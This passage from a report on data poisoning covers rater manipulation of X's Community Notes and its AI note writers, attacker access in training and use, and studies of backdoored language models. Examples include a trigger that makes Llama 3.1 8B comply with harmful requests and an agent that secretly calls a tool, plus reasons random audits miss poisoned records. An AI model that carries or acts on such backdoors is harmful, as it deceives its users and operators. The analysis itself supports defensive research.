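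Suppose one camp of raters sits at 0.5 on the scale and an equally large one at −0.5, and $\mu$ and every $i_u$ equal 0.17, a typical value. Keeping those numbers fixed, the formula gives these scores:

| Ratings | Helpfulness score $i_n$ | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps rate the note helpful | 0.574 | Yes |
| One camp rates it helpful, the other not helpful | 0.139 | No |
| Only one camp rates it, as helpful | 0.275 | No |

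In the last case, the score stays below 0.30 however many supporters from the same camp join in. A political party therefore cannot get a partisan note shown just by mobilising its members. But if both camps support a note, members of one camp can lower its score by rating it not helpful.

### What studies found about manipulation by raters

Raters seem to have tried to suppress corrective notes during the 2024 UK election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together to protect tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservatives. They posted notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on the same tweets as unhelpful. Across 84 tweets, an unusually high proportion of visible notes disappeared. Some notes survived, and Indicator doesn't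 know who organised the accounts.

A model almost certainly learned from this input, which is less clear in the cases of Tay and Gmail. X regularly recalculates the scores from the ratings it has received, so the accounts' ratings entered the scoring model unless one of X's filters removed them. There is no separate retraining months later that would give an engineer a chance to inspect the data.

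Raters can also block a note without any known coordination. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, a delay in an automated results feed led to a rumour about a supposed count of zero votes for the candidate Pratt. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes explaining this, but X showed none of them. The notes had enough ratings but not enough agreement across camps. DiResta concludes that one party's supporters can in effect veto a basic fact-check. The ratings may look much the same whether those supporters are following a plan or sincerely believe the rumour.

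Truong and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many dishonest raters it would take to hide notes on a large scale. They ran X's published code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters, whose true opinions they knew. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes with one political leaning. When these dishonest raters made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every targeted note and left the other side's notes almost untouched. When honest raters were already polarised or chose notes according to their politics, as few as 5% of raters acting dishonestly could hide nine in ten of the targeted notes.

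X tries to filter out unreliable raters by excluding people whose ratings match the final verdict on a note less than two thirds of the time. This works while dishonest raters are rare. In simulations where dishonest raters marked down helpful notes of every leaning, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they were changing the verdicts used to judge them.

Even without an attack, the simulated system withheld 30% to 40% of the helpful notes when all raters were honest and unpolarised and the number of ratings was realistic. A real drop in published notes might therefore be hard to attribute to manipulation.

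A group's share of all raters matters less than its share of the ratings on the notes it targets. Five percent of Community Notes' roughly 1.3 million raters would be 65,000 accounts, which would cost nearly $200,000 a month at $3 a month for each phone number. The five accounts in the UK did not need numbers or money on that scale because they concentrated on a few tweets.

Very active raters have more influence on X's Community Notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from January 2021 to December 2025 and found that a fifth of the raters supplied about four fifths of them. The most active tenth was also more politically polarised than the rest. When the researchers deleted the ratings of the ten most active people and reran X's code, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%, would no longer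 have been published.

Those ten people may all have been honest, and the code could change the status of old notes, which X normally locks after two weeks. The simulation still gives an idea of what an attacker might gain by taking over a few established accounts instead of opening thousands of new ones.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite aim, which is to get a poor note shown. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X. In simulation, the team showed that a group of accounts could build rating histories that made them appear to disagree politically. If the accounts then all supported the same note, the scoring model would treat their support as agreement between opponents.

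The researchers calculated how many added ratings would push real notes from January 2025 over the threshold. They included only notes less than two weeks old with at least ten ratings. Among notes with a below-median score, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten added ratings. Among all notes below 0.40, the share was up to 31.6%, mostly because many were already close to the threshold. None of the notes that the model had scored low enough to class as not helpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few.

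They estimate the cost at about $30 a note, almost all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. That figure covers one month and leaves out the six months an account must exist before it can rate notes. An attacker might spread the expense by using the same accounts on many notes, but X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way.

The simulation covered only the central formula, without X's other safeguards. It also assumed that nobody else would react, but a newly visible note attracts new raters, who may vote it down. X has since added a check that recalculates the score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the result is too different. Because the attacker cannot choose whom X asks, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts if X asked 1% of raters.

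It is hard to tell how often poor notes get through. The security company Alice examined 2,018 posts promoting material from Pravda, a Russian propaganda network, and found Community Notes on 156 of them. By its count, 12% of those notes, or about 19, supported the propaganda. Alice has a commercial interest in such findings, and a bad note may be an honest mistake.

### AI writers that learn from ratings

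Until 2025, a manipulated rating could affect only the scoring of notes. In September 2025, X let AI systems write notes for the first time. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 24 active AI writers, which had produced 31,464 notes by March 2026, 7.4% of all notes in those seven months. In June 2026, X's own Community Writer alone proposed 41% of all notes and supplied 52% of those that X showed as helpful, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026).

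Several of the Community Writer's models are trained on data from contributors. One of its two language models is a version of X's chatbot Grok, further trained on what people previously found helpful. Another customised version of Grok was trained on Community Notes data to predict whether a draft will succeed, and the system discards drafts that probably won't. A smaller model selects posts worth writing about, based on which earlier posts received a helpful note. Another was trained on past ratings to determine when to delete a note that is doing badly.

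Human raters still decide which notes X shows, and their ratings also help train the next version of the note writer, so a coordinated group could influence both. If the group hides accurate notes about one party's politicians, those notes enter the training data as failures. A writer trained on them could learn to propose fewer such notes, even on posts the group has never seen. This would be targeted poisoning, but Miller and colleagues do not report a case of it, and the group would have to distort enough ratings to have an effect among millions of honest ones.

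Contributors can also influence AI-written notes without the model being trained on their feedback. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions written by early May, together with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note.

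A false suggestion could do harm if it looked like a factual correction. It would affect only the note it was meant to correct, and the next raters could reject it. It could poison a model only if X later trained one on the revised notes or their ratings.

### Moderation models trained across phones or servers

Gmail's filter and Community Notes each use data that one company holds centrally. Researchers have proposed federated learning for moderation where this is impossible or undesirable, especially for private messages. A phone could train a toxicity classifier on messages that its owner has marked as abusive. The platform would see neither the messages nor the labels, so it would have to trust the owner to label them correctly.

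Another proposal is to use federated learning across networks such as Mastodon, which consist of thousands of independent servers. Each server has its own moderators, and small servers may not have enough labelled posts to train a good classifier. The servers could act as clients, much as hospitals do in FeTS. But a Mastodon server is much easier to set up than a hospital and requires only some technical knowledge. If a federation admitted every server, an attacker could join with as many servers as they liked.

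The labels would also vary between servers because their rules differ. One server may remove sexual jokes that another allows, so an attacker could pass off false labels as the result of unusual rules.

It is unclear whether any large platform trains a moderation model this way. Google's Gboard keyboard shows that phones can handle the training, but Gboard predicts what people will type and can check its predictions against the words they choose. A model trained on phones to recognise abuse has no such check and depends on the phones' owners to supply honest labels.

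## What an attacker must control in training and in use

Write access is the ability to add or change training data or updates, and test-time access is the ability to choose or alter the inputs that reach the finished model. Most attacks need only one. For example, a phone owner who marks harmless messages as abusive has write access and may change a moderation model, but cannot choose which messages other people's phones will check with it.

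### Access and knowledge

Few contributors can change both the content of a training example and its label. A forum user writes a comment but may be unable to set its label, and an annotator can set only the label. An analyst who exports hospital records can often change both. NIST calls the forum user's inability to set labels a "label limit" and notes that backdoors typically require more poisoned examples under this limit.

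Attackers also differ in their test-time access, meaning how much they control the input to a model in use. A user can reword a post until it gets past the filter. A doctor who has taken five pictures of the same mole can choose which one to submit, and even that choice counts as test-time access if a model reads the picture.

An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their ability to change its training data. Someone who downloads a published chest X-ray model can inspect every parameter but cannot change the images it learned from, while a technician may be able to alter hundreds of training images without ever seeing the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send in inputs and read the answers. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

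Some attacks require very little knowledge of the training data or the model. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by altering only the part of a training program that measures the model's errors. Their attacker knew the task and roughly what data and model to expect, but never saw the training data or the finished model. People who contribute data normally can't change the training program, so they can't use this method.

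### What each attack needs

The table includes evasion, which leaves the model alone, for comparison.

| Attack | Write access | Test-time access | Useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | Yes | No | Little, if the attacker can falsify many labels |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | What the targeted inputs look like |
| Backdoor with an artificial trigger | Yes | Yes | The trigger |
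| Backdoor with a natural trigger | Yes | No | A feature that some ordinary inputs contain |
| Evasion | No | Yes | The model, or its answers to trial inputs |
| Exploiting a shortcut the model already has | No | Yes | The training data or the finished model |

Targeted poisoning needs no test-time access because the model makes the chosen errors on ordinary inputs. But the attacker has to know which inputs to target. An insider who wants a model to miss tuberculosis in patients under 20 needs to see the patients' ages and have access to enough of their X-rays. NIST reports that attacks on a group require minimal knowledge of the model, and that the number of poisoned examples grows with the size of the group. Targeting a single patient is harder because the attacker has to know roughly what that patient's future X-ray will look like.

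An artificial trigger, such as the black square that Nwadike and colleagues used, does not occur in ordinary X-rays. Someone has to add it to training images and then, perhaps months later, to the X-ray of the patient the attacker wants the model to misdiagnose. NIST states that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

That rule has an exception. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe "semantic" backdoors, whose triggers already appear in some ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a model classes every review containing a certain name as positive. The people who write those reviews need not know that there is an attack. The difference can be put in terms of two sets:

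$$X^{*} \cap X = \varnothing \ \text{ (artificial trigger)} \qquad\qquad X^{*} \subset X \ \text{ (natural trigger)}$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs that the model receives in ordinary use, and $X^{*}$ is the set of inputs that contain the trigger. If the two sets share no inputs, somebody must alter an input to set off the backdoor, but if $X^{*}$ lies inside $X$, the attacker can wait for an ordinary input to set it off.

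A natural trigger also has to be rare so that the platform doesn't notice the loss of accuracy. If one comment in 2,000 mentions a certain politician, a toxicity classifier that misclassifies every such comment loses at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. If one comment in five mentions the politician, the loss could reach 20 points.

Natural triggers are most useful to an attacker who cannot alter the model's inputs. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. A backdoor in the shared model would make every car that uses it misread the original advertisement, whereas without poisoning the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards.

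An attacker may instead pick an object that only they have, such as an unusual hat. They then don't need to edit any image file, but somebody has to wear the hat in front of the camera, so the attack again needs test-time access. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) attacked federated learning using natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses. They object that most experiments use artificial patches in the corner of an image, which are unlikely to arise in practice. The choice of trigger also changes who could carry out the attack. In a hospital, adding a patch requires access to the image file, while putting an object in the picture only requires access to the examination room.

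Some models make errors that look like the result of a backdoor, even though nobody poisoned their training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attack in which poisoned training data made an image classifier favour the label "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A tennis ball could also skew the answers of an unpoisoned model trained on the same dataset, ImageNet. Anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it with test-time access alone. The COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from had this kind of weakness.

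Attackers who can change a model's inputs at test time may therefore have no reason to poison its training data. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) points out that evasion and artificial-trigger backdoors both require changing the input, but only backdoors also require interfering with training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov see the small trigger as a backdoor's main advantage, since it can be a single pixel. A general-purpose pattern that fools an unpoisoned model has to change perhaps 2% to 10% of the input. A spammer who can try a hundred wordings in an afternoon gains little from a smaller trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in commercial use.

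Write access to the training data matters most to attackers who cannot change the inputs they want the model to get wrong. Their realistic options are targeted poisoning and natural triggers, although artificial triggers are easier to test in a laboratory.

### Who has which kind of access

The next table applies the two kinds of access to seven contributors, assuming that each acts alone.

| Contributor | Write access | Test-time access |
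|---|---|---|
| Forum user | Own posts, and labels if the platform treats reports as labels | Own posts |
| Annotator | Labels of assigned posts | None through the job |
| Patient | What they tell the doctor | What they tell the doctor at later visits |
| Scanner technician | Images, but not diagnoses | New images |
| Clinic that submits images for payment | Its past claims, if the insurer trains on them | Its new claims |
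| Hospital in a federation | Its own records and updates | Its own patients' inputs |
| Phone owner | Data on the phone, and updates if they alter the app | Inputs on the phone, and messages they send |

The forum user gets both kinds of access by posting comments. The current classifier judges each comment, and the comment may become a training example for the next classifier. The user can also see whether the comment stays up, which reveals something about how the classifier judged it. More accounts give the user more of both kinds of access. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to how much data the attacker controls, since the attacker has to create and maintain each account and keep moderators from removing it.

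Patients have much less control because hospital staff produce most of the inputs. A patient could lie about their symptoms, but one false history among thousands would hardly matter. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) describe data poisoning as infeasible when an organisation generates its own data or when the data is hard to modify, as with images from secure cameras. A hospital nearly meets these conditions for outsiders, but not for its own technicians and analysts.

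Unlike spammers, annotators have direct control over labels, but their job gives them none over the posts that the finished classifier will judge. Control over labels is enough for targeted poisoning. A backdoor with an artificial trigger also requires an account from which to post the trigger, which anyone can open on most platforms.

A dishonest hospital in a federation can influence the shared model, but it can alter only its own patients' data when the model is in use. For example, it could teach the model to react to a black square but could not add that square to X-rays taken elsewhere. To harm patients at another hospital, it would need targeted poisoning or a trigger that already appears in that hospital's images.

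What an attacker can do with their own phone depends on the model's task. On a keyboard, an artificial trigger would affect only the words suggested to the person who typed it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues therefore consider a backdoor that makes the keyboard suggest the attacker's chosen word when other people type certain sentences. A model that screens private messages for abuse is easier to exploit because the sender writes the text that the recipient's phone checks.

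### Patients' photographs and claims for payment

Some medical inputs come from patients. Suppose a dermatology service lets patients photograph a mole at home and upload the picture. The patient chooses the lighting, the angle and the mole, which could be somebody else's. If the service later trains on the uploads, the patient can also add to the training data, and a person with several accounts could submit hundreds of pictures. The service would then have much the same problem as a forum, except that the labels would probably come from a dermatologist or a laboratory test, so the patient could choose the pictures but not the diagnoses.

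Patients also usually want a correct diagnosis. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Sam Finlayson, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, suggests asking whether the person sending data to a model has different incentives from the person running it, and thinks the answer may be no in many settings. A patient who wants an earlier appointment might have a reason to make a mole look worse, but the strongest conflict of interest in medicine is over payment.

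*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) takes US insurance claims as its main example. A doctor's office describes each visit with billing codes, and the insurer uses software, increasingly with machine learning, to look for fraud and decide whether to pay. The office and the insurer have opposing financial interests, and some offices "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

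Other practices are harder to classify. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors on its website not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to use codes for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Each of those codes would be accurate, but the doctor would be choosing them for their effect on the insurer's decision. Doctors may also adjust their billing for the patient's benefit. Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) mentions doctors who avoid billing for procedures that would leave the patient with a huge bill.

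According to Finlayson's FAQ, doctors rarely learn why an insurer has rejected a claim, so they find out which codes work largely by guessing and checking. This amounts to a slow black-box attack. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and Finlayson had spoken to doctors who wanted more sophisticated software to improve their results.

Dishonest clinics could also use images to get claims approved. Finlayson and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insurer runs a photograph of a mole through a melanoma classifier before paying for the mole's removal. A clinic might first send pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking whose mole it was, the clinic might alter the right patient's picture in ways no human would notice. In the FAQ, Finlayson expects many doctors to be reluctant to send fakes but comfortable rotating a picture or choosing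 the most favourable of several. In 2019, Finlayson found no insurer or regulator using image models for approvals.

The article also considers motives other than making money from a claim. A doctor who is sure a patient needs a strong painkiller might add phrases to the record that get the prescription past an insurer's risk model. A company testing a drug might alter the images taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures an improvement.

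These are all examples of evasion, since the clinic, doctor or company changes an input to an existing model. They show that insurance claims are an exception to the contrast between hospitals and social media, because the people who prepare the inputs have a financial interest in the model's output. They are not evidence that anyone has poisoned an insurer's model, which a clinic could do only if the insurer trained on its claims.

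### Retraining on data from use

Developers retrain many models on data collected while an earlier version was in use, because diseases, slang and fraud change over time. Inputs from one period become training examples for the next, so people who could only submit inputs to a deployed model can also add to the training data for its successor.

Suppose a clinic sends an insurer an inflated claim in March, and the insurer's fraud detector fails to flag it. The insurer pays the claim and files it as legitimate. In June, the insurer trains a new detector on the claims it has paid and rejected. Because of the old detector's mistake, the inflated claim is now a training example with a false label, even though the clinic did nothing in June. This is data poisoning if the clinic sent a series of inflated claims so that the next detector would accept them, but contamination without an attack on the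 model if it only wanted the money in March.

The danger depends on who supplies the new labels. An insurer that has auditors check a random sample of paid claims can correct some of the detector's mistakes before training. A platform that treats every unreported post as harmless has no such check, so an insult that the filter misses and no reader reports will be labeled acceptable speech. In a hospital, a radiologist normally reviews the model's suggested diagnosis before it is archived, but if a busy radiologist signs it without looking closely, the model's error can become a training label for the next model.

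NIST describes the problem in factories and power plants, where operators use machine learning to detect attacks on industrial equipment. Normal sensor readings drift over time, so operators often retrain the detectors on recent data. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the retrained detector may then miss a real attack.

Federated models can also keep learning after their release. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues note that participants continuously update such models, so a malicious participant always has another chance of being selected. But the model may also unlearn a backdoor as honest updates arrive, so a phone owner who took part only once could lose any influence they had gained.

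A hospital can avoid the loop by keeping a model unchanged after testing it. Write access to that version then ends when the training data is complete, so a technician who takes X-rays afterwards has only test-time access. But the model may become less accurate as patients and scanners change.

### How often outsiders have access

The best figures on third-party access to AI systems in practice come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, the researchers surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, 15.5% of them at health care companies, and asked whether third parties could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs.

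Third parties had access to the training data in 6.6% of cases, or about 18 of the 271. In 4.7%, they had access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model, which an artificial-trigger backdoor requires. By comparison, 39.5% said that third parties could send inputs to the finished model, and 48.1% said that they could not. Outsiders who could send inputs usually had no access to the training data, so they could only use evasion or exploit shortcuts the model already had.

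Researchers have usually assumed conditions much more favorable to the attacker. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with an earlier review of published attacks, mostly on image models. In 13 of 16 papers on untargeted poisoning, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, the attacker altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered 10% to 30%, and in the other 12, less than 10%. In the collection of 112,120 chest X-rays that Nwadike and colleagues used, 10% to 30% would be roughly 11,000 to 34,000 images, which a scanner technician would need years to produce.

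The 6.6% may underestimate exposure because it covers only direct access to the final training data. Attackers can also tamper with data at its source before a company collects it. Among respondents whose training data was closed to third parties, 47.1% used no data from public sources such as the internet, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from such sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% started with a model that someone else had trained and trained it further on their own data. Such a model may already contain a backdoor, even if nobody tampers with the company's own data.

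The survey also provides little information about insiders. Grosse and colleagues distinguish third parties from a company's employees and clients, so a hospital technician would not count as a third party, however many training images they could change. It is less clear whether an employee of a social network would have classified its users as clients or third parties. The paper gives no separate access figures for health care or social media.

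The 6.6% figure may be too high in another respect, since the question was whether third parties could access the data, and access can mean permission to read it but not change it. Respondents answered anonymously, based on what they knew about their own projects. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online groups, and most worked for companies in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which applies to shares near 50%. The sample wasn't random, but if it had been, the margin for a share of 6.6% would be about 3 points.

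Newer surveys have not replaced these figures. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, mainly about their training and their concern about attacks. In 2025, the security and compliance company IO polled 3,000 security managers, and 26% said their organisation had suffered a data poisoning attack (*A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, Infosecurity Magazine).

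That is about four times the share of projects in the 2023 survey whose training data was open to third parties. Insiders, contaminated public data and a looser idea of what counts as poisoning could explain part of the difference. IO also sells security products, and the magazine's article does not explain how the managers recognised an attack or who had access to their data.

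## How a few poisoned examples stay hidden in a pooled dataset

Poisoned records are hard to find in a pooled dataset, even though the people training a model on it can open every record. Nobody reads a million records one by one, and a reviewer who opens a poisoned one may see nothing wrong with it.

### What a random check can find

Suppose several hospitals have pooled a million chest X-rays, and an insider has tampered with 250 of them. Abtahi and colleagues use the same numbers in an example. A reviewer draws $n$ records at random from a dataset of $N$ records, $b$ of which are bad. The probability that the sample contains at least one bad record is approximately

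$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{b}{N}\right)^{n}$$

If one record in 4,000 is poisoned, a reviewer who checks 1,000 random records has a $1 - 0.99975^{1000}$, or about 22%, chance of seeing at least one poisoned record. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer needs to check about 12,000. At two minutes per X-ray, that would take a radiologist 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

These figures apply only if the reviewer recognises every bad record on sight. If the reviewer recognises only half, the chance of finding at least one by checking 1,000 records falls to 12%, and a 95% chance requires checking about 24,000.

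Even a successful check leaves most of the bad records in the dataset. A sample of 12,000 contains three of the 250 on average, so about 247 remain. The reviewer also has to recognise those three as part of an attack, which is difficult because the same sample contains about 120 ordinary mistakes if one diagnosis in a hundred is honestly wrong.

The work grows with the dataset when the number of bad records stays the same:

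| Records in the dataset | Share that is bad | Records to check for a 95% chance of including a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 12,000 |

Poisoned examples are easier to find if a reviewer knows which contributor supplied them. If 50 hospitals each supplied 20,000 X-rays and all 250 bad ones came from one hospital, they would make up 1.25% of that hospital's images, and checking about 240 of its records would probably be enough to find one. A reviewer who doesn't know which hospital to suspect has to check 240 records at each of them, or 12,000 in total, which is about as many as when sampling the pooled dataset at random.

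### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A large dataset hides an insider's attack only if 250 altered X-rays can still change a model trained on a million. If the attack needed 1% of the data instead, the insider would have to alter 10,000 X-rays, and a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered image.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models were trained on more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest normally did. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

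The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The attack worked about equally well when the researchers trained the two smallest model sizes on half or twice the usual amount of clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning is closer to what a hospital or a social network would do. The backdoor made the model Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed.

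Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours they triggered as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a language model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

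Later studies show that a backdoor can require far fewer or far more than 250 poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to a model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed at least 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, and one with 7 billion needed only 15, or 2.7% of its training set. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten pieces of text that all had to appear together. With ten pieces, most attempts failed even with 10,000 poisoned examples.

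*SilentCall* (2026) falls in between. The study's backdoor made an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it usually did, and adding clean data did not prevent it.

A larger clean dataset offers language models little protection by itself. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the model and on how complicated a rule it has to learn.

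### Medical misinformation in training text

In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues studied false information that, unlike a backdoor, affects a language model's answers to ordinary medical questions. According to NYU Langone, the New York health system where they work, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written misinformation. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

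The researchers chose 60 medical topics. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that the training data mentioned each topic well over 200,000 times on average, so replacing even half a percent of them would have meant more than 1,000 replacements per topic. The poisoned models gave more false answers on both the chosen topics and medical topics the attack had not targeted. The team then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still did harm.

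*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. The models' scores on standard language tests did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have noticed the increase. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

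Alber and colleagues measured false articles as a share of the training text, so their result does not show that a fixed number of them is enough for a dataset of any size. In the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, the 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words and word fragments), fewer than the 2.6 million that would make up 0.001% of the set.

TechSpot reports that neither better prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the poisoned models. The researchers therefore developed a program to check the models' answers. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the statements about them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

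The program does not find the poisoned documents, and the model stays poisoned. The program can also check only general medical statements. A knowledge graph can be used to catch a chatbot recommending the wrong drug for a disease, but it contains nothing about whether a particular patient's X-ray shows pneumonia.

### The claim that 100 to 500 images are enough

Abtahi and colleagues claim that, in medical AI generally, 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack to succeed, whatever the size of the dataset. Several of their attack scenarios depend on this claim. They support it with a table of earlier experiments, most of which did not involve medical images.

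For convolutional networks, a common type of model for X-rays and tissue slides, the table gives 100 to 500 poisoned images in datasets of 10,000 to a million. It cites *BadNets*, a 2019 paper by Gu and colleagues. For test data, the table lists two standard collections of everyday photographs and "some medical imaging datasets", which it does not name. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite earlier work by the same group for the claim that backdoor attacks need a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%, which would be at least 100,000 images in a dataset of a million.

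The table also gives a figure of 200 to 400 images for vision transformers, a type of image model. It cites a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, who cannot have tested vision transformers because researchers did not introduce them until about two years later.

The evidence on language models is better, but the table attributes some of it to the wrong paper. It cites a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues for models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the range that Souly and colleagues tested. For clinical decision support, it cites Rando and Tramèr (2023), who poisoned the human feedback used to train a general chatbot. Souly and colleagues point out that neither study varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Of the papers behind the table's figures for language models, only the Souly paper could therefore show that dataset size hardly matters, and it used general text, not patients' records.

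Abtahi and colleagues also offer repetition as an explanation. A model usually goes through its training data three to five times, so it processes 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times, which they consider enough however much clean data there is. But the clean data is repeated just as often, so the ratio of poisoned to clean samples stays the same. In five passes through a million images, the model processes poisoned images 1,250 times and clean ones almost 5 million times.

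The claim may still be right for X-rays. The chest X-ray experiment by Nwadike and colleagues cannot settle it, because 40% of the training images carried the trigger. A direct test would train the same model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million X-rays, with the same 250 poisoned images each time. Without such a test, the figure of 100 to 500 for medical images is extrapolated mostly from text and everyday photographs.

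### Labels that look correct

If an analyst relabels obvious pneumonia as "normal", a radiologist who opens the image will notice. In clean-label poisoning, a competent reviewer would accept the label on every poisoned example. The attacker influences the model by controlling what the examples contain or choosing which ones to contribute, and doesn't need access to the labels. Scanner technicians and forum users, who usually can't set labels, could therefore attempt it.

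A reviewer might check an X-ray labelled "pneumonia", see pneumonia and accept the label. But the model may be learning to associate the diagnosis with some other feature of the image. The COVID-19 models that recognised the source of an X-ray made this kind of mistake with correctly labelled images and no attacker.

Attacks of this kind can require many poisoned examples. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested one whose trigger was a writing style. On a hate-speech dataset, the attack success rate was zero when 0.5% of the training examples were poisoned and rose to about 0.6 at 10%. On film reviews, poisoning 1% to 2% was enough for a success rate close to 1. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed around 0.90 throughout.

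On a platform with 100,000 training comments, poisoning 10% would mean 10,000 comments in the same unusual style. According to the study, someone inspecting the data is more likely to spot the pattern when there is more poison. A reviewer who reads one comment at a time may miss it, because each label is correct. Reading a hundred comments from the same accounts in a row would give the reviewer a better chance of noticing it.

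Clean-label poison also tends to collect under one label. If the attacker wants the model to answer "harmless", the poisoned comments are harmless and correctly labeled. *SCR* (2026), which tested filters on twelve backdoor attacks, therefore reports clean-label poison both as a share of the whole dataset and as a share of the target class, meaning all examples with the label the attacker wants. If a tenth of the examples have that label, poison that makes up 1% of the dataset makes up 10% of the class. But a reviewer usually doesn't know which label the attacker has chosen.

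### When honest experts disagree

A reviewer who finds a doubtful label still has to decide whether it is an attack, a mistake or a difference of opinion. Abtahi and colleagues state that radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, even in expert panels, but they cite no source for the figure. The rate probably varies considerably with the disease and the type of image.

If radiologists disagreed on 3% to 5% of the million X-rays in the pooled dataset, a second reading of every image would produce 30,000 to 50,000 honest disagreements. Even if all 250 poisoned images had false diagnoses and the second radiologist caught every one, they would make up less than 1% of the disputed cases. A third radiologist could settle many of these cases, but would have to read tens of thousands of X-rays.

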